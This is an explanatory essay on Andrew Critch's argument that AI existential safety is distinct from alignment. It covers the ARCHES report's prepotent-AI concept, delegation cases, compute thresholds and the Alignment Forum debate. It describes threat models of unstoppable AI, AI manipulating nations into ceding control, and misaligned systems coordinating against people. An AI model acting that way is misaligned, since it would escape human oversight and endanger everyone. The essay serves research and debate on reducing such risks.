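# AI existential safety as a target distinct from alignment: Andrew Critch's argument

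## Early 2020: the ARCHES report on prepotent AI, delegation and research directions

AI existential safety means preventing artificial intelligence from causing human extinction, or something morally as serious. AI alignment, in Andrew Critch's narrow sense, means getting an AI system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what some person or institution wants. During 2020 Critch, a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, argued that these are different problems, and that researchers could do well at alignment and still leave humanity at risk of extinction. People often treat the two as one problem, which is reasonable given that hardly anyone wants humanity to die out.

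The argument began in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long report that Critch wrote with David Krueger, then at the Mila institute in Montreal (Critch and Krueger, 2020). They considered how each of twenty-nine directions in AI research might make human extinction less likely. Most researchers at the time used "AI safety" to mean something narrower, such as preventing accidents with badly designed systems, and "alignment" to mean building systems that behave as their users intend. Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that had discussed existential risk at length. Of the five agendas from 2014 to 2018 that they compared with their report, none discussed existential risk directly, and four did not directly address AI systems that serve several stakeholders.

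They confined themselves to extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. (Critch widened the target that November to take in outcomes as morally serious as extinction.)

### Prepotent AI

The central concept of the report is prepotence. An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would:

- transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions; and
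- do so in a way that no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to try.

Steering the change does not count as stopping it. A system that people could switch off, but never agree to switch off, isn't prepotent, because the definition concerns what people could do if they agreed. "System" here means any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units or their makers cooperate.

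Critch and Krueger name three capabilities that might be enough for prepotence. *Technological autonomy* means outdoing the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined at new research and engineering. Such a system could build prepotent systems, or become one by expanding its activities until humans could no more contend with them than other animals can with human industry. *Replication speed* means self-copying that uses up physical resources faster than civilization can intervene. A virus can kill a far more intelligent host this way, since it only has to get past the immune system. *Social acumen* means manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. They cite the role of one man's words in bringing about the Holocaust as evidence that language can do damage on that scale.

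None of these requires a system that is good at everything, which is the reason for the new word. "Transformative AI", a term from the funder Open Philanthropy, corresponds roughly to the first clause of the definition, so prepotent AI is transformative AI that people can't stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. He argued that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable, but his argument seems to assume that the system approximates a rational agent, an assumption Critch and Krueger prefer to avoid. CHAI's announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020), described prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to come sooner.

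### Would people survive it?

Prepotent AI is not bad by definition. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned (misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI) if its deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. This is an odd use of "misaligned", because it would include a system that ruined the atmosphere while doing exactly what its owner asked, but not one that ignored its owner and made everyone miserable, though it left them alive. The advantage is that people who could never agree on what "aligned with humanity" means can still agree on this criterion.

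ARCHES uses the human fragility argument to conclude that a prepotent system that nobody has tried to make safe will probably be MPAI, and so unsurvivable. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation, while machines can already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars. A prepotent system, by definition, changes the Earth globally and in a way nobody can reverse. Many such changes, if they kept compounding, would eventually violate one of the conditions people need, and people cannot survive without all of them.

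As a made-up example, suppose there are ten conditions, each with a 5% chance of failing, and one failure is enough. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But they would hardly be independent, since developers who had gotten a system to preserve the oxygen because people breathe it would presumably have gotten it to preserve the water too. If the failures always occur together, the chance is 5%.

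The argument relies more heavily on a comparison with planets. Critch and Krueger write that an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent system would most likely be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be. This is right about planets, but developers build AI systems deliberately, mostly for human customers, and the systems start work on an Earth that already supports people. A prepotent system might still use up the conditions that people need, but the planet comparison can't be used to estimate how likely that is. Critch and Krueger more or less concede this. They say the risk depends on the distribution from which the system comes, which depends in turn on how much coordinated effort people put into safety, and they leave open how much effort would be enough. They mention Charles Perrow's theory that catastrophic failures are normal in complex, tightly coupled systems, but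 also organizations that have managed hazardous technology for decades without incident.

A weaker but still uncomfortable claim remains. If nobody can undo the changes a prepotent system makes, and nobody has a rigorous theory of what keeps humans alive on a global scale, then whoever proposes to deploy such a system owes everyone else a good argument that humans can survive it.

### How someone might deploy it anyway

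Critch and Krueger sort the possible mistakes with a decision tree, asking questions about the developers in order and stopping at the first "yes".

- **Type 1a, uncoordinated development.** Was there no single team with primary responsibility for building the MPAI?
- **Type 1b, unrecognized prepotence.** Did the team fail to see that the system was prepotent or would become so?
- **Type 1c, unrecognized misalignment.** Did the team fail to see that it was misaligned or would become so?
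- **Type 1d, involuntary deployment.** Did deployment happen without the team's permission, say through an accident or a theft?
- **Type 1e, voluntary deployment.** This is the remainder: the team knew, and went ahead out of indifference, malice or confusion.

The tree covers every case by construction. ARCHES also lists four hazardous social conditions that make these mistakes more likely: unsafe development races, economic displacement of humans, human enfeeblement (people growing physically or mentally weaker as they rely on machines), and impaired discourse about existential safety, for instance because the subject has become politicized. It doesn't claim that this list is complete.

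Type 1a is the easiest to miss when considering one system at a time. Suppose group A deploys a powerful AI system to manage an online service for machine learning development. The system isn't prepotent because it lacks a key cognitive ability. Around the same time, group B releases an open-source algorithm. A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes prepotent. Nobody designed the combination, so nobody tried to align it with human survival. A careful safety review at either group could have passed that group's product if it looked only at that product.

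The tree puts this case under type 1a rather than 1b, even though A's system became prepotent and A failed to foresee it, because the question about responsibility comes first. Critch built a later taxonomy, in 2023, around the same question. The classification affects the remedy. A better forecast of A's own system would not have been enough, so Critch and Krueger call for respected assessments of what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination. They liken the accumulation of such releases to pollution. Members of both groups might suspect the danger and still have local incentives to carry on, as countries do with carbon emissions.

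### From one person and one system to many

What alignment means is at least somewhat clear for one AI system and one person, but much less clear for several people who disagree. With several systems, it is also unclear whether each should be aligned with its own stakeholder or whether alignment should be judged for all of them together. Critch and Krueger therefore organize the report around delegation, in which people hand a task or responsibility to one or more AI systems. They label each case by the number of human stakeholders and then the number of AI systems. A person with one AI assistant is single/single, a person directing a team of AI agents is single/multi, a committee overseeing one system is multi/single, and rival firms whose systems deal with one another are multi/multi. The "single" human can be an institution if it is organized well enough for an AI system to model it as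 one person.

Delegation of any kind depends on three human capabilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of the situation when comprehension and instruction have failed, for example by shutting the system down. Critch and Krueger illustrate these with a chief executive, Alice, and an employee, Bob. Alice needs some idea of how Bob works, a way to explain what she wants, and the ability to revoke his building access if he starts behaving erratically.

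Most technical work on catastrophic AI risk had dealt with the single/single case. Critch and Krueger doubt that a powerful system would stay in it for long, and they give four pathways out:

- Outsiders will want to own or share control of a system with that much potential for impact.
- The creators may fall out over how to use it, especially if they were never confident of succeeding and so never settled the matter in advance.
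- The creators can make money by selling copies.
- Other research groups, having seen what the system can do, will want to reproduce it.

From this, ARCHES concludes that soon after someone finds a way for one stakeholder to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will likely be incentives that lead to many stakeholders, many systems, or both. It calls this the multiplicity thesis. A sufficiently determined developer or government might resist these incentives, but resisting for long would itself take a good deal of coordination.

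On the optimistic view, society would handle multi/multi problems by ordinary non-technical means, so there is no pressing need to solve them in advance. For example, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty banning chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, came in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. On the pessimistic view, people would struggle without technical preparation. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, for example, the trading algorithms of competing firms interacted to produce one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets. Neither precedent settles much, because 14 years, though quick for a treaty, might be very slow for AI, and the flash crash happened in a market that could recover from it.

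Without taking a side, Critch and Krueger make the value judgment that it is wise to work out the technical challenges of multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. Critch was more definite in the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Critch thinks the most likely source of existential risk is externalities (harms that fall on people outside a transaction) from many AIs and their stakeholders competing where industry has no natural incentive to deal with the problem.

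### Research benefits, deployment harms

The multiplicity thesis implies that single/single alignment research is useful but that deploying its results can be harmful. Understanding how one system serves one person helps researchers understand how many systems serve many people. But suppose a breakthrough makes it possible to build AI systems that serve their users well, and several companies release them to different customers. This creates a multi/multi situation, and the designers have not accounted for how the systems will interact. If the systems are collectively powerful enough, the result could be dangerous, and the breakthrough would have caused it. Society usually learns from releasing things too early, but it could not do so if the release caused human extinction.

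A solution that works for one AI system can fail when many systems use it. For example, a procedure for safely shutting down one system might fail when applied to a thousand at once. Similarly, it is fairly safe for one doctor in a hospital to take a sick day, but if every doctor takes one at once, patients die. A good single/single solution could also encourage racing, since developers who have one may feel readier to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back.

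This argument is about order and timing, and it doesn't imply that alignment research is bad. Critch and Krueger call alignment the "first and simplest prerequisite" for safely integrating highly intelligent AI into society. In practice, the argument means that multi/multi research has to keep pace with alignment research, but their own list of directions is weighted heavily toward work outside the multi/multi category.

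| Delegation | Number of directions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 12 | Transparency, preference learning, shutdown methods |
| Single/multi | 8 | Models of coordination, hierarchies of AI systems with human oversight |
| Multi/single | 5 | Private deliberation for overseeing committees, shared control of a system |
| Multi/multi | 4 | Capacity oversight criteria, economic roles in which AI would not replace humans |

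The counts exaggerate the imbalance, because Critch and Krueger place each direction under the earliest heading where it is relevant, and some work, such as transparency, is useful under all the later headings too. Still, the later parts of the report are thinner. For control in the single/multi case, they describe some problems and leave other researchers to find directions worth pursuing.

ARCHES also does not rank its 29 research directions by importance. For each one, it describes a scenario in which the research would reduce existential risk and discusses how it might backfire. Critch published scores a few months later, but for a different list of ten research areas.

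### Capacity oversight and compute thresholds

Direction 26, on capacity oversight criteria, is the one lawmakers have since come closest to putting into practice. The aim is to identify the capacities that are necessary, or sufficient, for a research group to develop prepotent AI. Governments could then require groups with those capacities to register and submit to audits. The direction belongs under multi/multi comprehension because it lets outsiders understand systems that somebody else owns. Various US farming rules already work this way, taking effect once a farm passes a certain level of production, land area or fuel storage. For AI, the relevant quantities might be data, communication bandwidth or processing power.

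Society would eventually have to sort computing activities into those that are obviously safe, those that call for self-imposed precautions, those that require outside regulation, and those that nobody may undertake. It is hard to locate the boundaries between these classes without building prepotent systems to test them. Critch and Krueger suggest starting with games, by measuring how processing speed, memory and parallelism affect the ability to beat humans or other algorithms. They hope eventually for a theory that predicts when one system will dominate another without having to test the systems against each other.

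ARCHES describes three ways this could go wrong. Experiments on dominance could select for systems that tend toward prepotence. Malicious groups could learn from published results what to acquire. And developers could build systems close to a published limit, as drivers tend to drive at or near the speed limit. Regulators should therefore expect many developers to operate just below the limit when they set it.

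Several governments have since adopted thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two. The European Union's AI Act imposes requirements on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class that includes models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The United States' AI Diffusion Framework, as it stood in April 2025, set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. These rules are narrower than direction 26 because they cover the training of a particular model, not everything a research group has the capacity to build.

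*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve notification requirements and closer evaluation, and that they update the thresholds and add other measures over time. Without updates, the thresholds will cover more and more models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, concluded that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

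On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. This was new evidence on how well compute tracks capability. Many of the models used considerably less than 10²⁶, which suggests that Anthropic wasn't aiming to stay just below the regulatory threshold. There is also a commercial reason to use less compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the big AI companies have invested heavily in algorithmic efficiency, running many experiments before they commit to a long and costly training run. Anthropic would also be unlikely to ask for a lower threshold if it were trying to stay under the current one, and according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026),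 a Chinese news report, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company has recommended since June that regulators lower it to 10²⁵. McCandlish thinks this change may affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" in the disclosure means Anthropic's largest models could have used more. The thread's author worried more broadly that international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters will not work if frontier models need so little.

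So the 10²⁶ line seems to be becoming less effective even without anyone gaming it, because developers get more capability out of each operation. A lower line would catch more of these models, but David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a 10²⁵ cutoff could burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Sacks put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, which now looks too high for most of the year's Claude models.

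Kaplan was responding to a different kind of limit, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November. Developers would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. They would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a set milestone. This is closer to what Critch and Krueger wanted, because loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a developer could stay within a loss limit and still make its models much more capable.

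## November 2020: the argument that alignment is not enough for existential safety

Five months after ARCHES, Critch (2020) argued outright in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* that progress in alignment will not be enough to keep humanity safe. This worry was about half of Critch's reason for writing the post. It appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, several of whom replied at length.

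### Five terms

Critch distinguishes existential safety and alignment from three related terms. The first, *AI safety*, means getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, so it covers self-driving cars as well as superintelligences. Critch also divides alignment into two kinds. A system has intent alignment if it tries to do what a person or institution wants, and impact alignment if it succeeds. A medical assistant that tries to choose the right drug but chooses the wrong one has intent alignment without impact alignment.

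*AI ethics* refers to the principles that developers and AI systems should follow, and *AI governance* refers to identifying and enforcing norms for them. Critch thinks the word "should" draws ethics discussions toward edge cases where people disagree. Governance discussions focus more on enforcing what people can agree on, which suits a goal as widely shared as avoiding extinction.

The November definition widens existential safety beyond extinction to include two kinds of future that Bostrom counts as existential catastrophes but Critch and Krueger had left out. Civilization either never reaches technological maturity or reaches it in a way that is dismal and irreparable. The change is a little surprising because, according to the blog post *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch had still preferred only two months earlier to keep "existential risk"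 for extinction and call the rest "societal-scale risks".

The wider target is harder to agree on. The ARCHES definition excludes a permanent world dictatorship that keeps everyone fed, but the new one might include it, depending on how bad one thinks such a regime would be. Still, little of the argument that follows depends on the change.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Some people use "alignment" to mean the much broader goal of ensuring that people develop and use AI in ways that fit human values. Critch thinks this goal is important and deserves a name, but that it should be called something else. AI researchers already lean toward the narrow meaning of "alignment". That usage goes back at least to a 2002 conference paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter, which, as far as Critch knows, had no connection with existential safety. AI governance, at least in democracies, is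 already about the broad goal. Critch suggests "humanitarian AI governance" or "civilizational alignment" for anyone who needs a term for it.

This choice makes the thesis much easier to defend. In the broad sense, the claim that alignment is not enough for existential safety is close to a contradiction, since ensuring that AI is used in line with human values would presumably include ensuring that it doesn't kill everyone. In the narrow sense, the claim is almost obvious, because a system can do exactly what its owner wants when the owner wants something terrible. The narrow sense was also less settled than the post suggests. In June, Critch and Krueger had written that the values in question could be those of a human, an institution, "or humanity as a whole".

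Paul Christiano, whose 2018 account of intent alignment Critch cites, commented under Critch's post that separate terms were a good idea and that the definitions were generally fine, though "AI existential safety forum" would be a bit of a mouthful. But Christiano disagreed with much of the rest.

Critch gives four reasons for keeping "alignment" and "existential safety" apart:

1. Using them as synonyms won't last as "alignment" becomes more popular. It will also annoy both the people who want to discuss existential safety and the people who want to discuss alignment, since each group thinks its own subject is obviously the one that matters.
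2. Alignment is a cluster of well-defined technical problems that are worth solving for many reasons. It deserves a name that doesn't secretly mean preventing extinction.
3. Existential safety is also a problem that researchers can define technically, or so Critch claims. It deserves a name that doesn't secretly mean getting systems to do what the user asks.
4. Alignment does not automatically help existential safety. Making it help takes steering at the scale of society, and people who treat the words as synonyms will be slower to notice new dangers that alignment solutions could create.

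The points about naming would hold even if solving alignment guaranteed human survival. The claim that it doesn't needs an argument of its own.

At least one person had this confusion. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* was written by someone who had assumed, without examining the assumption, that solving alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe. Hearing Critch question this on a podcast changed their mind. They could not remember seeing anyone raise the issue on the Alignment Forum.

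### The alignment revolution

Suppose that single/single alignment research succeeds, and companies learn to build systems that are powerful enough to transform the economy and that each reliably serve whoever is in charge of them. Critch expects the companies to sell these systems rather than hoard them, for four reasons:

- Sales bring in money, and also information from buyers and users.
- Hoarding would look antisocial next to selling the systems or giving them away.
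- Selling lets society find out what the systems can do and adjust to them, which gives critics of hoarding a concrete moral argument.
- Political elites will be happier if the technical elite shares.

This builds on the multiplicity thesis from ARCHES. Critch calls the result the "alignment revolution".

Society then becomes much harder to understand. Unless people work very hard to keep its structure simple and legible, they will lose track of important international developments, and so lose the ability to hold the world economy accountable for keeping them happy and alive. Things will happen too fast for humans to monitor, so algorithms will have to do the monitoring. As Critch puts it, an "algorithmic society" will need an "algorithmic government". People could in principle agree to slow down instead, but Critch doubts that existing legal norms are developed enough to manage such an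 economy stably. (Critch does think these norms are much better than the replacements that many computer scientists naively offer.)

One problem with law is that a harm is easier to define and punish when one party is responsible than when it comes from several parties interacting. According to Critch, having to deal with other systems also makes a system's environment more complicated, which leaves it less capacity to consider bystanders.

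Critch used the familiar example of pollution in the podcast discussed in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*. Nobody wants everyone else to pollute the air, but each person gains from driving to work and bears only a tiny share of the damage. An AI system perfectly aligned with a driver would help the driver get to work, even though driving pollutes the air.

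This is incomplete as an argument about extinction. An economy that nobody can oversee might destroy the conditions people need to live, but it might also just be confusing, as the present one already is to most of us. The owners of aligned systems presumably want to go on living, so the danger has to be one they all want to avoid but can't avoid alone. Such dangers are possible, but the November post has no worked example that ends in extinction. Critch wrote a follow-up in 2021 to supply examples.

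The argument also depends heavily on the premise that companies will sell widely. Critch admits that this could be wrong, and welcomes research on the case where one group keeps the technology to itself. Raemon, a LessWrong team member who later reviewed the post, saw this as a basic difference in worldview. Researchers in the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tended to expect the first developer of general AI to gain an overwhelming advantage. On Raemon's reading, Critch expects AI to arrive in smaller pieces, and much of the danger to come from how they interact. Someone who expects a single winner has reason to worry much less about an alignment revolution and much more about whether the winner's system does what it should.

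### "Too soon to think about"

Critch grants that single/single research is a good first step and that many alignment researchers see their work this way. But capabilities researchers had seen their own work similarly, as a step toward safe and useful applications. Over the 2010s, more and more people in the field came to think that these researchers hadn't looked far enough ahead.

In 2011, after some months of reflecting on a presentation by the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, Critch concluded that deep learning would probably take off. Contrary to Ng's opinion, Critch also thought that this would create a need for a lot of alignment work, but AI researchers said it was too soon to think about alignment. In 2020 Critch had the same feeling that alignment would take off during the 2020s and 2030s and create a need for what Critch called "AI civility" work, which many alignment researchers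 considered premature. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes Critch describing this on the podcast as déjà vu. Once companies can align a system with a customer, they can sell it, which leaves no more time to prepare.

Critch was right in 2011, which is a good reason to listen to him, but the situation now differs in an important way. When capabilities researchers put off alignment, hardly anyone else was working on it. But people have spent thousands of years working out how parties with different interests can live together, and have developed courts, treaties, elections and markets as a result. Perhaps alignment researchers can leave the rest to those institutions.

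### Would existing institutions be enough?

Commenting on Critch's post, Christiano described two default routes from single/single alignment to a world of many people and many systems, and thought they might get us a long way. First, an organization can use alignment techniques just as an individual can, so people can keep forming firms and governments in the usual ways, and those organizations will use AI. Second, AI systems that each represent one person can deal with one another in markets and democracies.

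Christiano then discussed the alignment revolution. In his view, if society becomes too complex to follow, one remedy is AI that better represents people's interests in understanding and changing it, but building such AI is a single/single alignment problem. If the law can't keep up, people should improve it as the demands on it grow, and computer scientists are probably not the best people to do that. Researchers could also make AI relatively better at the tasks that help guide society. Christiano considered both kinds of work very important, but they didn't look much like the technical research Critch was recommending.

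Another commenter, Sammy Martin, thought it was too early to say that AI needs only the same improvements as governance in general. Experiments on how learning systems behave in social dilemmas might show that AI systems tend to coordinate in damaging ways, and that a particular new regulation would fix this. Christiano agreed that it would be premature to rule this out, but still wanted to know why Critch thought one kind of research was so much more important than the other.

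Critch replied in 2021 that giving everyone an aligned system amounts to "turning up the volume" on individual agency. That does not automatically make a society healthier or better able to survive, and it might hasten a destructive outcome. In a thought experiment from ARCHES, Critch and Krueger ask the reader to imagine that, ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster. These people are as well aligned with their own wishes as anyone could be. Science and diplomacy might speed up enormously. But if polluting industries sped up most, they could wreck the environment very quickly, and the upheaval could lead many groups to try to seize power by destructive means.

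Critch thinks that aligning systems even more closely with their users would not solve this. He argues that developers should build systems that "fit into" society, which is different from serving it. A system that fits in has a suitable structure as well as a suitable objective. It is transparent, and other people can see that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise, people will fight over what the system is doing and whether it is fair, which adds political instability and competitive pressure.

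A very well-aligned system might change its own structure to become compatible with other systems, since its user is better off in a stable society. Critch would rather not rely on that. He thinks systems must be compatible from the beginning to reduce existential risk to tolerable levels, such as below 3% or 1%.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since a transparent system can be a single system, and ARCHES lists transparency under single/single research. The difference is in who gets to inspect the system. Suppose a trading firm wants to keep its strategy secret. A system aligned with the firm will help hide the strategy, and better alignment will make it better at hiding, even if regulators and rival firms would all be safer if they could inspect it. Christiano could reply that governments already force companies to publish accounts, and could force them to open up their AI systems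 too. But a disclosure rule achieves little if nobody can interpret what the companies disclose, so I think Critch is right that some technical work has to come before the law. It is much less clear that existing institutions would fail even if they had the tools to interpret AI systems.

The commenter William_S suggested that aligned AI systems able to capture people's considered preferences might find solutions to many of the remaining problems, but granted that humans would want to understand enough themselves to check the answers. In the post, Critch calls it a "terrible idea" to leave questions of social choice to future AI systems, because people who had never worked on those questions would be less able to tell whether the answers were reasonable.

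### Necessary, or merely not sufficient?

Hardly anyone in the thread claimed that alignment was sufficient for existential safety. Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student at CHAI, commented that alignment solutions are "necessary, but not sufficient" for it, at least if one accepts the usual arguments about how hard alignment is. ARCHES had also called alignment a prerequisite. But in the November post, Critch makes the stronger claim that contributions to alignment are "generally unhelpful" to existential safety, partly because they lead to earlier deployment.

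Critch considers two main ways alignment might help and objects to both. Alignment could be a metaphor for making AI's global effects compatible with human existence, but the metaphor leaves out the complications of involving many people and many systems. Someone could also use aligned AI to govern powerful technology and make the world safer, but Critch sees this as essentially a plan to take over the world.

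Christiano replied that this leaves out the standard argument. AI systems may end up trying to do things that no one wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than humans. Giving developers better control over what their systems are trying to do makes this less likely. That benefit is direct, not metaphorical, and doesn't require anyone to take over the world. Neither does using aligned AI to help people negotiate or draft agreements, another of Christiano's examples.

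Filan similarly argued that people will want powerful AI systems for useful work, including regulating other AI systems. Filan associated Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky with arguments that it is difficult to make such systems do what their creators want. Developers may fail to specify the right objective (the outer alignment problem), or optimization may produce a system that pursues a different objective (the inner alignment problem). Either failure could be an existential catastrophe.

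Critch seems to believe, roughly, that single/single alignment is necessary but that extra work on it is unhelpful because other people will do enough of it anyway. According to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, he argued in the podcast that companies will eventually have to solve single/single alignment because they can't sell a powerful system that doesn't do what anybody wants.

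The commenter Nisan would believe Critch's claim if AI products that pass a company's internal review and don't immediately provoke lawsuits would be aligned well enough not to end the world. Nisan didn't think they would be. Companies have an incentive to deploy carelessly aligned AI, so Nisan thought both single/single and multi-stakeholder work would need special effort.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, estimated a 10% risk of existentially bad failures of intent alignment if nobody motivated by the long-term future intervened. Shah put the risk that low mainly because the existing incentives are strong. Shah might therefore agree with Critch about the incentives and disagree mostly about governance, about which Shah was much more optimistic. But even this fairly optimistic estimate is a problem for the claim that alignment work is unhelpful. If Critch wants total existential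 risk below 3%, a 10% risk from intent alignment failures alone is far too much to leave to the market.

Nisan also argued that some multi-stakeholder methods may need single/single alignment first. Once developers can build an agent that does what one person wants, they can build one that helps two people draw up a contract for their mutual benefit, within limits set by a third person. Slipshod alignment might not be good enough, because any error about what one party wants would carry over into the contract. If so, the multi-stakeholder work may not be able to come first, at least for methods like this one.

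### Kosoy's three outcomes

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, recast Critch's thesis as a question about three kinds of progress. The first is progress in AI capability. The second is progress in "atomic" alignment, which aligns one system with one user, and the third is progress in "social" alignment, which aligns all AI systems together with society as a whole. The relative speeds lead to roughly three outcomes:

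- **Outcome A.** Atomic alignment falls behind capability. Transformative AI serves no user, and the future contains almost nothing that people value.
- **Outcome B.** Atomic alignment keeps up but social alignment doesn't. Transformative AI serves a small minority, who gain absolute power and abuse it. Factions may also go to war.
- **Outcome C.** Both keep up, and the future is good for everyone.

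Kosoy would arguably rank C above B and B above A, although some versions of B could be worse than A. The kind of alignment to work on then depends on further assumptions.

| If one assumes that... | ...the priority is |
|---|---|
| Developers will solve atomic alignment in time anyway | Social alignment |
| Atomic alignment is hard, and social alignment becomes fairly easy after it | Atomic alignment |
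| Social alignment can't advance until atomic alignment reaches some milestone | Atomic alignment, for now |
| Outcome B would be tolerable for people outside the elite | Atomic alignment |
| Outcome B would be terrible for people outside the elite | Social alignment |

Critch's position fits the first row, and Nisan's argument about contracts fits the third. Kosoy was not convinced that social alignment should be the main focus and asked for more detailed arguments about these assumptions.

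Christiano asked why a failure of social alignment would lead to outcome B at all, given that firms and governments could use AI to represent their shareholders and constituents. Kosoy answered that it depends on how quickly power grows with investment in AI:

- If heavy investment produces one system that dominates everything, that system must be democratic by design, or there must be very robust control over who has access to it.
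- If there are many powerful systems, but far fewer than there are people, then the systems need to be good at coordinating with one another.
- If ordinary people's systems are collectively as powerful as those of firms and governments, a free market still leads to outcome B, because organizations with capital will keep using AI to gain power until everyone else is irrelevant. Kosoy thought that preventing this might take regulation as drastic as the state's monopoly on violence.

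Kosoy added that if atomic alignment is flawed, it might be better for AI systems to be bad at coordinating. This is another reason to care about the order of research, since methods that help well-aligned systems cooperate could also help badly aligned ones cooperate against people.

Christiano also suspected that Critch was less worried about outcome B than about failures in which no one gets what they want, even though atomic alignment succeeds. Such failures fit the pollution example much better, but they don't clearly match any of Kosoy's three outcomes. If that is the danger, it doesn't matter how kindly an elite would treat everyone else, and even people who expect to be in the elite have a selfish reason to want social alignment.

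## November 2020: the ranking of ten research areas, and how it has held up

Critch devoted most of the November post to appraising and scoring ten areas of AI research, for students and researchers thinking of moving into work on existential safety. Unlike the directions in ARCHES, these were all fields in which people were already publishing.

### Governance demands

Critch thinks that technical research can help existential safety mainly by anticipating, legitimizing and fulfilling the governance demands of the next 10 to 30 years. A governance demand is social or political pressure for AI to produce or avoid some effect on society, such as "AI technology should be fair" or "AI technology should not lead to human extinction", and it differs from consumer demand. For example, Critch reads Twitter's decision to maintain a civic integrity policy as a response to pressure from its employees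 and the surrounding society.

Research matters because lawmakers and professional bodies rarely adopt a requirement that looks impossible to meet. If the necessary methods are ten years of research away, companies can keep saying, sincerely or not, that the demand is unreasonable, which is harder to say once the methods exist. So a computer scientist who guesses early what people will demand, and publishes the beginnings of a solution, makes the eventual rule easier to pass. Critch calls this the most important kind of work a computer scientist can do for existential safety, but adds that researchers must not exaggerate how complete their solutions are. A company that meets the demand also helps, by disproving competitors' claims that it is unachievable.

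### The scores

Each area gets three kinds of score out of ten:

- **Helpfulness** is how much the likely results of contributions to the area would help existential safety. Critch doesn't assume that only safety-minded people will use the results, so an area loses points if others are likely to use them badly.
- **Educational value** is how much more effective a researcher who cares about existential safety would become by studying the area or working in it.
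- **Neglect** is how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks is necessary. A fashionable area can still be neglected in this sense.

Critch called the scores "entirely subjective" and gave essentially no weight to other researchers' opinions. In the table's second column, "zero" means that the research leaves out human stakeholders.

| Area | Humans/AI systems | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 (forecast) |
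|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness (coping with unfamiliar conditions) | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and decisions) | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimization | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
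| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Helpfulness tends to rise with the number of people involved. The zero-human areas average 2, the single/single areas 4.75, and the areas with several stakeholders 7. But the single/single areas alone run from 1 to 8, the full range of the table, with interpretability tying for the top score. Critch's expectations about what companies will do with the results are a better guide to the scores than the number of people.

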